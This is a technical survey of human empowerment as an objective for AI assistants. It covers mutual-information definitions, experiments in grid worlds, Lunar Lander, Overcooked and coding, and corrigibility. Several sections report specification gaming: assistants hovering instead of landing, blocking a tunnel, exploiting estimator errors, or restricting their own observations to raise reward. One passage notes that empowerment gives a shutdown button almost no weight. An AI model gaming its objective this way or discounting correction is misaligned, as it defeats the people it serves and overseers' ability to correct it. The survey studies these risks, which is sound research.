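# Human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and how it can be gamed

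## The idea of an assistant that increases what people can do

Human empowerment is the proposal that an AI assistant should increase what a person can do, instead of working out what the person wants and bringing it about. Such an assistant would remove obstacles and create options, and leave the choice among them to the person. The idea comes from work on robots and simulated agents, where researchers measure an agent's control over its surroundings in bits of information. AI safety researchers have since taken it up, partly because they hope that people who keep control over the world will also keep control over their machines.

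Here, the *assistant* is the AI system whose objective is under discussion, and the *principal* is the person or group that the assistant should serve and that may correct it. An *optimizer* is any process, such as training or planning, that searches for the behaviour that scores highest on an objective. A formula that describes helpfulness well in ordinary cases can still describe it badly in the unusual cases where a strong optimizer ends up.

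### The trouble with inferring goals

The more familiar way to build an assistant is to have it infer the goal of the person it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a framework for this in 2016, the assistance game, in which the person and the assistant both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) summarizes the assistant's task as learning the reward from what the person does. The assistant therefore has to act without being sure what it is trying to promote.

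Behaviour is weak evidence of what people want because it also depends on how well they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observed behaviour does not uniquely determine a person's preferences and planning ability. Someone who keeps losing at cards may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the true explanation still looks no better than others that would badly mislead an assistant. An assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake would solve it, but observation alone cannot supply one.

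An assistant that tries to infer a person's goal can obstruct that goal if it guesses wrong. In a small experiment, *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see which cell the person was trying to reach. When given two candidate goals, one of them correct, an assistant that inferred the goal succeeded in all 100 trials. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when the list included every cell. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, and the person waited beside it, giving no further evidence of the goal, until time ran out. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but the person took nearly five steps on average, compared with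 fewer than three with correct inference. Inference is therefore better when the list of goals is short and correct, and the argument for empowerment is that people can seldom be sure they have such a list.

People's goals can also change. Myers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change them, and that even a slightly wrong reward function can produce directly harmful behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an assistant that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, because those goals can change and may be unidentifiable. Assistance games can accommodate some change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round, as long as the whole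 sequence is fixed before play begins, but it also proves fundamental limits on learning in an adaptive setting.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more radical objection. If some human values are truly incommensurable, there is no "true utility function" for the assistant to estimate, and being uncertain about which function a person has doesn't account for the possibility that they have none. The paper also notes that a reward inferred in one environment may stop applying once the AI has changed that environment.

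Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry a person down the hall, but it would need to know that the person wants to get to the other end. It could instead move the objects aside, which leaves the person free to walk through, turn back or stay. For this it would still need to know some things about the person, such as what they can lift and where they can fit, but it wouldn't have to guess where they want to go.

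### Empowerment in bits

To train or plan with this idea one needs a number. The usual one starts from *mutual information*, which is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. Let A be a person's action and S′ the state of the world some time later. Then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, which measures how uncertain that state is to an observer who does not know the action. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the action. With n equally likely outcomes, entropy is log₂ n bits. The first term is large when many things might happen, and subtracting the second removes the part of that variety due to chance.

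Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence. In communications engineering it is the most information a channel can carry from sender to receiver, over all the ways the sender might choose signals, so it is a property of the channel and not of anyone's habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the world as a channel, with an agent's actions as the signals going in and its later sensor readings as the signals coming out. They named the capacity of this channel *empowerment*. In the notation above, for a current state s,

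E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where p(a) ranges over all probability distributions on the available actions. Many later authors, like the formula here, use the state of the world in place of the sensor reading.

For example, a person might have to leave a room by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. If the person is equally likely to choose each door, H(S′) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. H(S′ | A) is 0 because the choice of door determines the outcome. No other distribution over the doors gives a larger difference between the two, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. Locking two of the doors reduces it to 1 bit. If all four doors work but lead to the same hall, empowerment is 0 bits because the person's choice doesn't affect where they end up. Empowerment is also 0 if each door opens at random onto one of four rooms, because H(S′) and H(S′ | A) are then both 2 bits.

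The figure of 1 bit assumes that staying put doesn't count as an outcome. If it does count, and trying a locked door leaves the person where they were, then two locked doors leave three outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. The grid world of Klyubin and colleagues counts staying put, so an agent that can step in four directions or do nothing has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Over n steps on an open grid, the value is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

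The definition takes a maximum over the ways a person could act, so the score doesn't depend on what they usually do. A person who has gone through the north door every morning for thirty years has the same 2 bits as one who picks a door on a whim. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximizing distribution as a way to score a state, not a prediction of how the person will behave. It also updates the definition. Klyubin and colleagues had the agent commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance, an *open-loop* plan. The 2026 paper uses a *closed-loop* version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The closed-loop score is never lower than the open-loop one, and in a deterministic world it equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable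 histories the person could bring about.

### From an agent's own control to a person's

Klyubin and colleagues originally proposed empowerment as a drive that would suit any organism or robot, with no task written into it, rather than as a theory of assistance. They argued that chimpanzees seeking status, people seeking money, and Othello players seeking positions with many available moves are all striving for situations in which they could do many different things. They summarized this as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Seeking empowerment also leads to a kind of self-preservation. If every action has the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, empowerment drops to zero at death, so an agent that seeks higher empowerment will avoid predators without a separate penalty for dying.

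In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) have the robot choose actions that maximize the human's empowerment instead of its own. In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops the human from passing but does not harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot's body blocks the beam, so the robot moves into the beam's path without any instruction about lasers. It does this only when the human is near enough to the barrier to pass. The same calculation keeps the robot from crowding the human, because a robot that stands too close is an obstacle.

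Salge and Polani combined this with the robot's own empowerment and the human's influence over what the robot senses, which keeps the robot within the human's reach. They did not offer it as a complete ethics. They also distinguished having an option from using it. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may rank a clifftop highly because it could jump from there, but not jump, because the fall would leave it with fewer options. The formula does not determine whether a person with the same option will leave it unused. Later researchers, including Du, Myers and their colleagues, turned the idea into methods for training assistants.

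*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes the boldest claim for empowerment, that an AI could use it to serve people's long-term interests without a detailed model of their values. The argument begins from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources, knowledge and continued existence. Cannell argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on a single path, which empowerment estimates directly. The paper also responds to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimize for it, by arguing that empowerment is by construction the proxy on which almost all goals converge.

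Readers of the essay objected that people value some things as ends in themselves. One commenter insisted that humans want to have fun and not to suffer for their own sake. The same goes for rest and the company of other people. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, had observed that an AI whose goal was to empower someone would want that person to accumulate resources and never spend them. The discussion also includes examples of people who deliberately give up options for the sake of something else, such as tourists who shut themselves in a submarine and protesters who have others tie them to a tree.

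Cannell concedes part of this, which is why the title includes the word "almost". The convergence holds in the limit where an agent values the distant future as much as the present, and mortal people do not. He would therefore have the AI learn people's short-term values directly, because he thinks those are much easier to learn, and use empowerment for the long term. He adds that many apparent sacrifices are exchanges. For example, money spent on an evening with friends brings social standing and influence.

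This concession matters more than it seems to, because learning short-term values requires inferring what people want, and optimizing for empowerment was supposed to make that unnecessary. Convergence also supports a weaker claim than Cannell needs. It implies that people with almost any goal have a reason to accept more options when they give up nothing to get them, but not that they would give up an afternoon with their children for more options. At some point people also have to stop acquiring means and use them, or the means serve no purpose.

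### Corrigibility and specification gaming

Cannell also holds that *corrigibility* is unnecessary if human empowerment is a sufficient objective. An AI is corrigible if it lets its principal correct, change or shut it down; stronger versions require it to help. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says an assistant should preserve these channels for correction, and explains how assistance games can lead it to do so. An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can treat their decision to switch it off as evidence of what they want, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

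Someone who doubts that any formula for empowerment is exactly right has more reason to want corrigibility. Plain empowerment counts stopping the assistant as one of the things a person can do, but gives it no extra weight. If a person can already bring about 1,000 distinguishable outcomes and a stop button adds one more, empowerment rises from log₂ 1000 to log₂ 1001, or by about 0.0014 bits. A lamp that the person can switch on and off independently of everything else doubles the number of outcomes and adds a whole bit. Max Harms has proposed a more direct route to corrigibility, a formula that defines it in terms of the principal's power.

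The lamp is a first example of *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the objective as written but misses what its designers intended. This can happen without a fault or any intent to trick, because the search for a high score can reach behaviour the designers did not foresee. Salge and Polani point out that Asimov's robot stories depend on such loopholes in laws written in ordinary language, and they proposed a mathematical measure partly to avoid the ambiguity of words. Mathematical measures also have loopholes, however. The original definition of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its sensor readings. Cannell notes that, under this definition, a command that echoes whatever an agent types would nearly maximize empowerment in a text world, and a mirror does much the same in a three-dimensional world. Using world states instead of sensor readings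 closes that gap. Heitzig and Potham expect others and warn of actions that seem empowering according to their metric but are not, so they have the AI maximize it only softly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

### The choices inside the objective

The designer of an objective of this kind must decide whose actions and which outcomes count, and must also choose a time horizon, a model of the person, a baseline, and a method of measurement. Each choice can make the score diverge from what the designer intended.

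When several people share an environment, giving one person more control may leave another with less. Salge and Polani call control over a shared variable a limited resource, because if one agent has all of it, the others have none. Under the formula, an assistant that serves a single principal has no reason to avoid reducing other people's control. Heitzig and Potham aggregate power over a whole population and give the most weight to those with the least, which raises the question of who belongs to the population.

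Empowerment depends on which outcomes are counted. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent could push in their grid. Five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits on the open grid to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. When they left the box out of the agent's sensor, the gain disappeared, even though the box still moved. The designer of an assistant similarly decides which differences in the world are worth a person's control, and a broad list will include many that the person does not care about. Heitzig and Potham propose an alternative, attainment-based power, which replaces the count of outcomes with a score for how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals.

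Salge and Polani call the time horizon the "central free parameter" of the calculation. A robot with a short horizon may stop a bullet, but it will also resist anything that restricts people now to protect their freedom later, as much environmental law does. Even simple help, such as opening a door or stepping aside, can fail if the horizon is too short. In a test by Franzmeyer and colleagues that Cannell describes, an assistant with enough foresight moved out of the way so that another agent could enter a tunnel and collect a reward at the end. With less foresight, it blocked the entrance because the tunnel itself offered few options.

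The standard definition of empowerment, channel capacity, ignores what a person can work out. Cannell observes that some strings of characters, short enough to type, would give whoever typed them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By the standard definition, that money is within everyone's reach. A milder problem is that an assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham include a model of human error, so that too many options lower the score. Myers and colleagues go further, dropping the maximum and computing mutual information from how the person actually behaves. By that measure, a person who always takes the north door scores 0 bits until the habit changes, however many other doors the assistant unlocks.

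An empowerment score also needs a baseline. If an assistant earns credit whenever a person's empowerment rises from one moment to the next, and loses nothing when it falls, it can repeatedly lock and unlock two doors, earning a bit each time. Comparing the person's empowerment with what it would be under a *null policy*, in which the assistant does nothing, removes this gain. But that requires predicting how the person's life would have gone without the assistant, and the baseline may be low if the person has relied on it for years.

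Finally, empowerment has to be measured. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes channel capacity exactly when there are few states and actions and the dynamics are known. In other cases, researchers use an *estimator*, a learned or sampled approximation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an estimator that trains a model to guess, from two successive states, which action led from one to the other. The quality of the guesses gives a lower bound on empowerment. Du and colleagues used the variance of the states that random actions lead to, which is quicker to compute but cruder. In their block world, with the person starting in a corner, using this measure lowered the success rate from 100 to 99 percent. Its inaccuracy could occasionally lead the assistant to put a block on the person's goal, a mistake also seen with goal inference.

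## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment

Researchers usually train an assistant to pursue an objective with *reinforcement learning*. The assistant tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. If the reward is a score of how much a person can do, the assistant learns to raise that score. Because training can take millions of steps, researchers have replaced channel capacity with quantities that are faster to compute. These quantities also differ in how much the assistant must know about the person.

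### A bonus for varied outcomes

Du and colleagues gave their assistant a reward with two parts:

R = R_task + c · E_human.

R_task covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and the weight c sets how much that estimate counts. In the block world of the previous section, the estimate was the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks at the end of 1,000 random sequences of moves.

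Counting fails when positions are continuous, because no two random sequences end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues therefore used the variance of the final states of a few simulated futures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this measures diversity, not channel capacity. In the formula for mutual information, the variance replaces H(S′) but leaves out H(S′ | A), the part due to chance. The shortcut is therefore reasonable only if noise is small and about equal everywhere, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. On a simulated pendulum, it correctly gave the highest score to the upright position. In the block world, its main drawback was that the person took longer to get from a corner to the goal, averaging 8.8 steps compared with 5.2 when the assistant used the count.

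The larger test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues trained a copilot that could replace the player's inputs with its own. The copilot could not see the flags and could infer their position only from the player's last 20 inputs. The task reward depended on landing between the flags, so the training used the player's true goal as well as the empowerment bonus. To compute the bonus, the researchers simulated ten random futures from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions.

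They began with simulated players, each a competent pilot with a built-in flaw. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated player | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

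The bonus helped three of the four players, including the one that did nothing, whose gain cannot have come from its actions having more effect. Some of the benefit came from steadying the craft, which made it crash less.

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one that had the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). They rated their sense of control higher with the bonus too (4.7 against 3.6), but this evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some players commented that the steadier craft responded less to the left and right thrusters.

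Performance depended heavily on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. As the weight rose, the copilot concentrated more on keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which could prevent landing altogether. The bonus favours staying in the air because a flying craft can still move in many directions, unlike a landed one. At lower weights, the task reward kept the copilot from staying up. The researchers chose the weight by counting successful landings. Both the task reward and this choice depended on knowing that the players wanted to land.

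### Widening another agent's choices

The method of Du and colleagues also needs a simulator in which the assistant can try out futures, and a list of the actions open to the person. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from watching alone. They rewarded it for the *choice* available to another agent, the leader, and defined choice in several ways:

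- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, given how the leader actually behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice is again H(S′) without the correction for chance. In a deterministic world the correction is zero, so entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state. When the helper is present, the researchers compute the entropy with the helper's actions held fixed, because otherwise the helper could earn reward by wandering about and making the joint state more varied. Immediate choice is much easier to compute, but it is highest when the leader is equally likely to take any action, so a leader who knows exactly where to go has little of it, even on open ground.

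In the smaller tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a leader to fetch an apple in a grid world while the helper moved at random. They then froze the leader's policy and trained the helper, whose only reward was the leader's choice. In one layout, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, provided it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards. In another layout, the dead-end tunnel described in the previous section, the helper blocked the entrance when it measured choice over a short horizon but gave a lot of weight to later rewards. With those settings, the leader's future choice counted heavily, but the horizon was too short to include the leader walking back out of the tunnel.

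Du and colleagues' method was also sensitive to the horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it on both layouts with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the tunnel clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both. They suspected this was because the score mixes the helper's own control with the leader's. Designers who know what the leader wants can check which horizon works, but they can't do this for an assistant meant for people whose goals nobody knows.

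The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. When a cooperative partner replaced a random one, the leader's immediate choice rose from 19 to 55 percent of its maximum and its reward from 4 to 94 percent, so choice rose along with success in this game. A helper trained only on the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers, and helpers trained on the leader's choice did better than those trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice gives the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. In both games, they computed choice directly from the leader's policy instead of having the helper estimate it, so the games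 did not test learning from observation.

Another experiment involved no movement through space. A helper received one unit each of three resources at every step and divided them between two consumers, each of whom wanted only some of them. Consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 34 percent of the time when the helper assigned resources at random. The failure rate was 8 percent when the helper knew their preferences, and between 7 and 8 percent when it maximized their choice.

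### Learning whether the person's action mattered

By 2024 the main obstacle was scale. Random futures say little about what a person can do in a crowded world, because most random sequences of actions go nowhere useful. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, replaced the simulation with learned representations. It also changed the target to *effective empowerment*, which is computed from how the person really behaves:

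E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t).

Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the current state, and s⁺ is a state at a random later time. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 put that later time further ahead on average. Because the formula adds up mutual information over the whole future, it rewards the assistant for doing things now that will give the person's actions more effect later.

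To estimate the mutual information, Myers and colleagues train neural networks on a matching task. A network sees a situation and has to pick out the future that really followed it from a batch that also contains futures from other moments. One version of the network knows what the person just did, and another does not. If knowing the person's action makes the true future easier to recognize, the action mattered. In symbols, the networks learn vectors φ (with the person's action), φ′ (without it) and ψ (for the future state), and the assistant's reward is

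r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺).

With perfect training, this reward equals the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s), apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information. Training repeats three steps: record the person and the assistant acting together, update the networks on the stored experience, and update the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward. The assistant needs to see the person's actions but does not need a list of goals or a simulator.

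Myers and colleagues first tested their method in the block world, with up to ten blocks instead of two. With two blocks, it eventually performed about as well as the method of Du and colleagues, but learned more slowly. With five or more, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate human play. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

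| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored much higher than the older methods, but those were weak baselines, since neither clearly beat a random assistant in any kitchen. The new method scored 21 to 40 percent higher than the random assistant. In one episode, the simulated person put an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant, which had been waiting, added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The assistant was amplifying the person's last action, which the objective rewards whether or not it is the fastest way to make soup.

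The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect such an assistant to be useful. Let J be the reward a person achieves on average over all the goals they might have, and let β measure how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. For γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees that the average reward is not too low. The proof assumes that the person could in time reach any state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is a strong one. Most arrangements of the atoms in a kitchen are of no interest to anyone. And since J is an average over goals, the theorem allows an assistant to do badly by a particular person.

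A later paper that Myers co-wrote shows how much can depend on rewards being evenly spread. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish effective empowerment from *potential empowerment*, their name for the channel-capacity version. They compare the two to a hiker on a mountain. Maximizing potential empowerment sends the hiker to the peak, where every trail is open, and keeps the hiker there, while maximizing effective empowerment has the hiker take the trails down. They prove that in a world with finitely many states and evenly spread rewards, a state with high potential empowerment also lets an agent adapt to a goal it learns about later. When rewards are uneven, such a state may give the agent no ability to adapt. In continuous worlds, potential empowerment can grow without limit while the ability to adapt stays arbitrarily small. Their results concern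 a single agent rather than an assistant, and their experiments use small grids, but the problem may still matter for assistants because people's goals are uneven.

Myers and colleagues name several risks of their method. The method assumes that the assistant and the person observe the same state. If the assistant can restrict what it observes, it may be able to raise its reward without helping. An assistant that maximizes empowerment might also discourage a couple from having a child, because a child would leave them fewer options for holidays. Anyone who reverses the sign of the reward gets an assistant that reduces a chosen person's control, which a politician could use against opponents.

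### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants often start well but write too much, so a programmer accepts a large block and then has to repair the part based on a wrong guess. Their solution is an assistant that writes the predictable text and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

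Training starts from finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and treats everything before the cut as the current state. It then asks a language model how likely the rest of the program is, one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) after another. It keeps the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold η:

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η.

This is the same as requiring a cumulative likelihood above 2^(−η). Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The cumulative likelihood is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.36 after four. With η = 0.32 the likelihood has to stay above 0.80, so the continuation ends after the third token. The researchers then *fine-tune* the assistant (train an existing model further) on these examples, so that it learns to write each selected continuation and stop. The model that estimates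 likelihood is given only the code, not the programming problem. Text that depends on the programmer's goal therefore tends to have a low likelihood, and the continuation tends to end before it.

The link to empowerment runs through an inequality. Let x be the next piece of text the programmer would write, and let F be the text that exists later on. The effective empowerment of writing x is

I(x; F) = H(x) − H(x | F) ≤ H(x),

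with everything conditional on the text so far. The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If the programmer's next words are almost certain, H(x) is close to zero, and writing them can give the programmer almost no influence over the result. The assistant might as well write them.

The procedure only approximates this argument. It uses a language model in place of the programmer's own habits, and it estimates the entropy from a single sample, the text that actually came next. That estimate can be far off. If one continuation has a probability of 0.6 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is nearly 5 bits, but the estimate from the likely continuation is only 0.74 bits. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on influence, so unpredictable text may carry as little influence as predictable text. The name of a temporary variable, for example, can be hard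 to guess and make no difference to the program. The method also does not measure whether the programmer has more influence after accepting a suggestion. It assumes that people who skip the routine parts reach the important decisions sooner.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. They trained three assistants, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, on solutions that the simulated programmer, a larger language model, had written to about 4,100 other problems. In each round of the test, the assistant proposed some code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer, the pair solved 17 to 18 percent of the problems with each of the three assistants. The best of the alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants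 trained on continuations of fixed or random length, reached 7 to 10 percent. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the gains ranged from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the smallest was about the size of the margin of error.

These tests also show that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of help, because short suggestions are easy to accept. The Llama programmer accepted 54 percent of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, compared with 32 percent from the empowering one. But it solved only 16 percent of the problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 28 percent with the empowering one. The paper therefore also uses a measure that gives a correct solution a lower score the more text the programmer had to read and write. The empowering assistants also scored higher on this measure.

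In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted more of its suggestions (8.1 percent against 6.2 percent) and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

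The empowering assistant also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, each about half as long. People may have preferred it for that reason alone, and the study did not compare it with an equally quiet assistant. The study also used a different threshold, η = 4, which the researchers chose after a pilot study. It lets a continuation run until its cumulative likelihood falls to one in sixteen. Each choice between two equally likely options halves that likelihood, so training examples could run through three such choices before stopping, and the assistant had not learned to stop at every decision.

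### What these tests could catch

These four methods have been tested only in small settings. Apart from pilot studies, 38 people have used the trained assistants, 20 of them to land a simulated spacecraft and 18 to write short Python programs. The other results come from grids, simple games and competition problems, mostly with simulated people whose policies never changed. None of the assistants could alter a person's goals or keep them misinformed, so the tests could not show whether they would.

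A test can reveal gaming only if the assistant can raise its score without helping and the researchers measure help separately. Lunar Lander met both conditions, because landings are easy to count and the copilot could raise its score by hovering. The dead end did too, because the helper could keep the leader's measured choice high by shutting the leader out of the tunnel. In both cases the researchers noticed the problem because they knew the goal. In Overcooked, the soup also provides an independent measure of help, but the assistant could only move about the kitchen and handle food and dishes, so it had less room to raise its score without helping.

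The coding study was unlikely to reveal gaming, because the assistant learns to imitate text that the threshold selects before training begins. It does not search for suggestions that would earn a higher empowerment score. Errors in the estimate can make it stop in the wrong place, but training does not reward it for exploiting them. This is an advantage of the method, but it would disappear if someone used the same estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning.

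More recent tests measure effects that the objective leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grid worlds. They rewarded the assistant for its user's effective empowerment over three steps, then measured the bystander's. The bystander's empowerment fell in 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Using many layouts makes the result less likely to depend on one convenient arrangement of walls. However, the assistant could still only move boxes and, in some versions, freeze the bystander.

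*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines empowerment in a broader, everyday sense in commercial chatbots. The study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several answers to a prompt, then kept the one scored highest by a *preference model*, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing from more answers optimizes more strongly for that score. The preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, but the paper warns that training on it may not reliably reduce them if people's ratings mostly reflect momentary satisfaction. It proposes preference models that also reward empowerment. The same procedure could test such a reward before training, by checking whether the highest-scoring answers still help people as the number of candidates grows.

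## When the assistant exploits the estimate

An assistant trained on an empowerment objective is rewarded based on an estimate of the person's empowerment, computed from recorded experience, rather than the true value. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the estimate, so the assistant can gain from errors in it. The kind of error depends on how the estimator works.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

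*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) explains why exact computation fails in complex settings. The computation required by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm grows with the number of possible action sequences times the square of the number of states. A computer can handle five possible moves over five steps, which give 3,125 sequences, in a room of 400 cells. If the state is instead a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 121 digits. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome of every action, which nobody knows in most settings.

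Mohamed and Rezende used a lower bound that Barber and Agakov had derived. It starts from the same mutual information, written the other way round:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′),

with everything conditional on the current state. H(A) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and H(A | S′) is what remains after someone sees the outcome. The second quantity equals −E[log p(A | S′)], where p is the true probability of the action given the outcome and E stands for an average. Since p is unknown, the method trains a *decoder* q, a network that guesses the action from the outcome. Using q in place of p changes the average by

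E[log p(A | S′)] − E[log q(A | S′)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] ≥ 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. It follows that

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(A | S′)],

and the bound falls short of the truth by exactly the average divergence. In the room with four doors, H(A) is 2 bits if the person is equally likely to take each door. A decoder that always gives the correct door a probability of 1 yields the true value, 2 bits. One that gives it a probability of 1/2 yields 1 bit, and one that guesses blindly yields 0, although the person has the same control in every case.

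Mohamed and Rezende checked the bound in rooms with at most 400 cells, where they could also compute empowerment exactly. In a layout with two rooms, their estimator, which worked from images, gave values that had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact ones and an R² of 0.90. In every layout, its highest values fell in the same places as the highest exact values. For an agent that only chooses where to go, ranking the places correctly matters more than getting each value right. But these rooms contained nothing the agent could move, and the agent was measuring its own control, so it knew the entropy of its own actions, H(A).

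An assistant also has to estimate H(A), the entropy of the person's actions, because the person chooses the actions. If it uses a learned model of the person's habits, a poor model makes the person look less predictable than they are. For example, the person who goes through the north door every morning has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. But if the model gives each of the four doors a probability of 1/4, and the decoder can tell which door the person took, the estimate is 2 bits. Decoder errors lower the estimate and errors in the model of the person raise it, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on effective empowerment.

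### Telling real outcomes from shuffled ones

Other estimators learn to distinguish actions paired with their real outcomes from actions paired with outcomes taken from elsewhere in the data. *InfoNCE* is the matching task that Myers and colleagues used. A network assigns a positive score f to each of K candidate outcomes, one of them real, and the estimate is the average of

log [ f(real outcome) / mean of f over all K candidates ].

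The real outcome is one of the K candidates, so its score cannot be more than K times the mean, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits, so an assistant that raised a person's control from 8 bits to 12 would get no extra reward. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports a case in which the true value was 8 bits and the estimate levelled off near 7, the logarithm of the batch size. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the estimate can stay far below the true value even when log K is above it.

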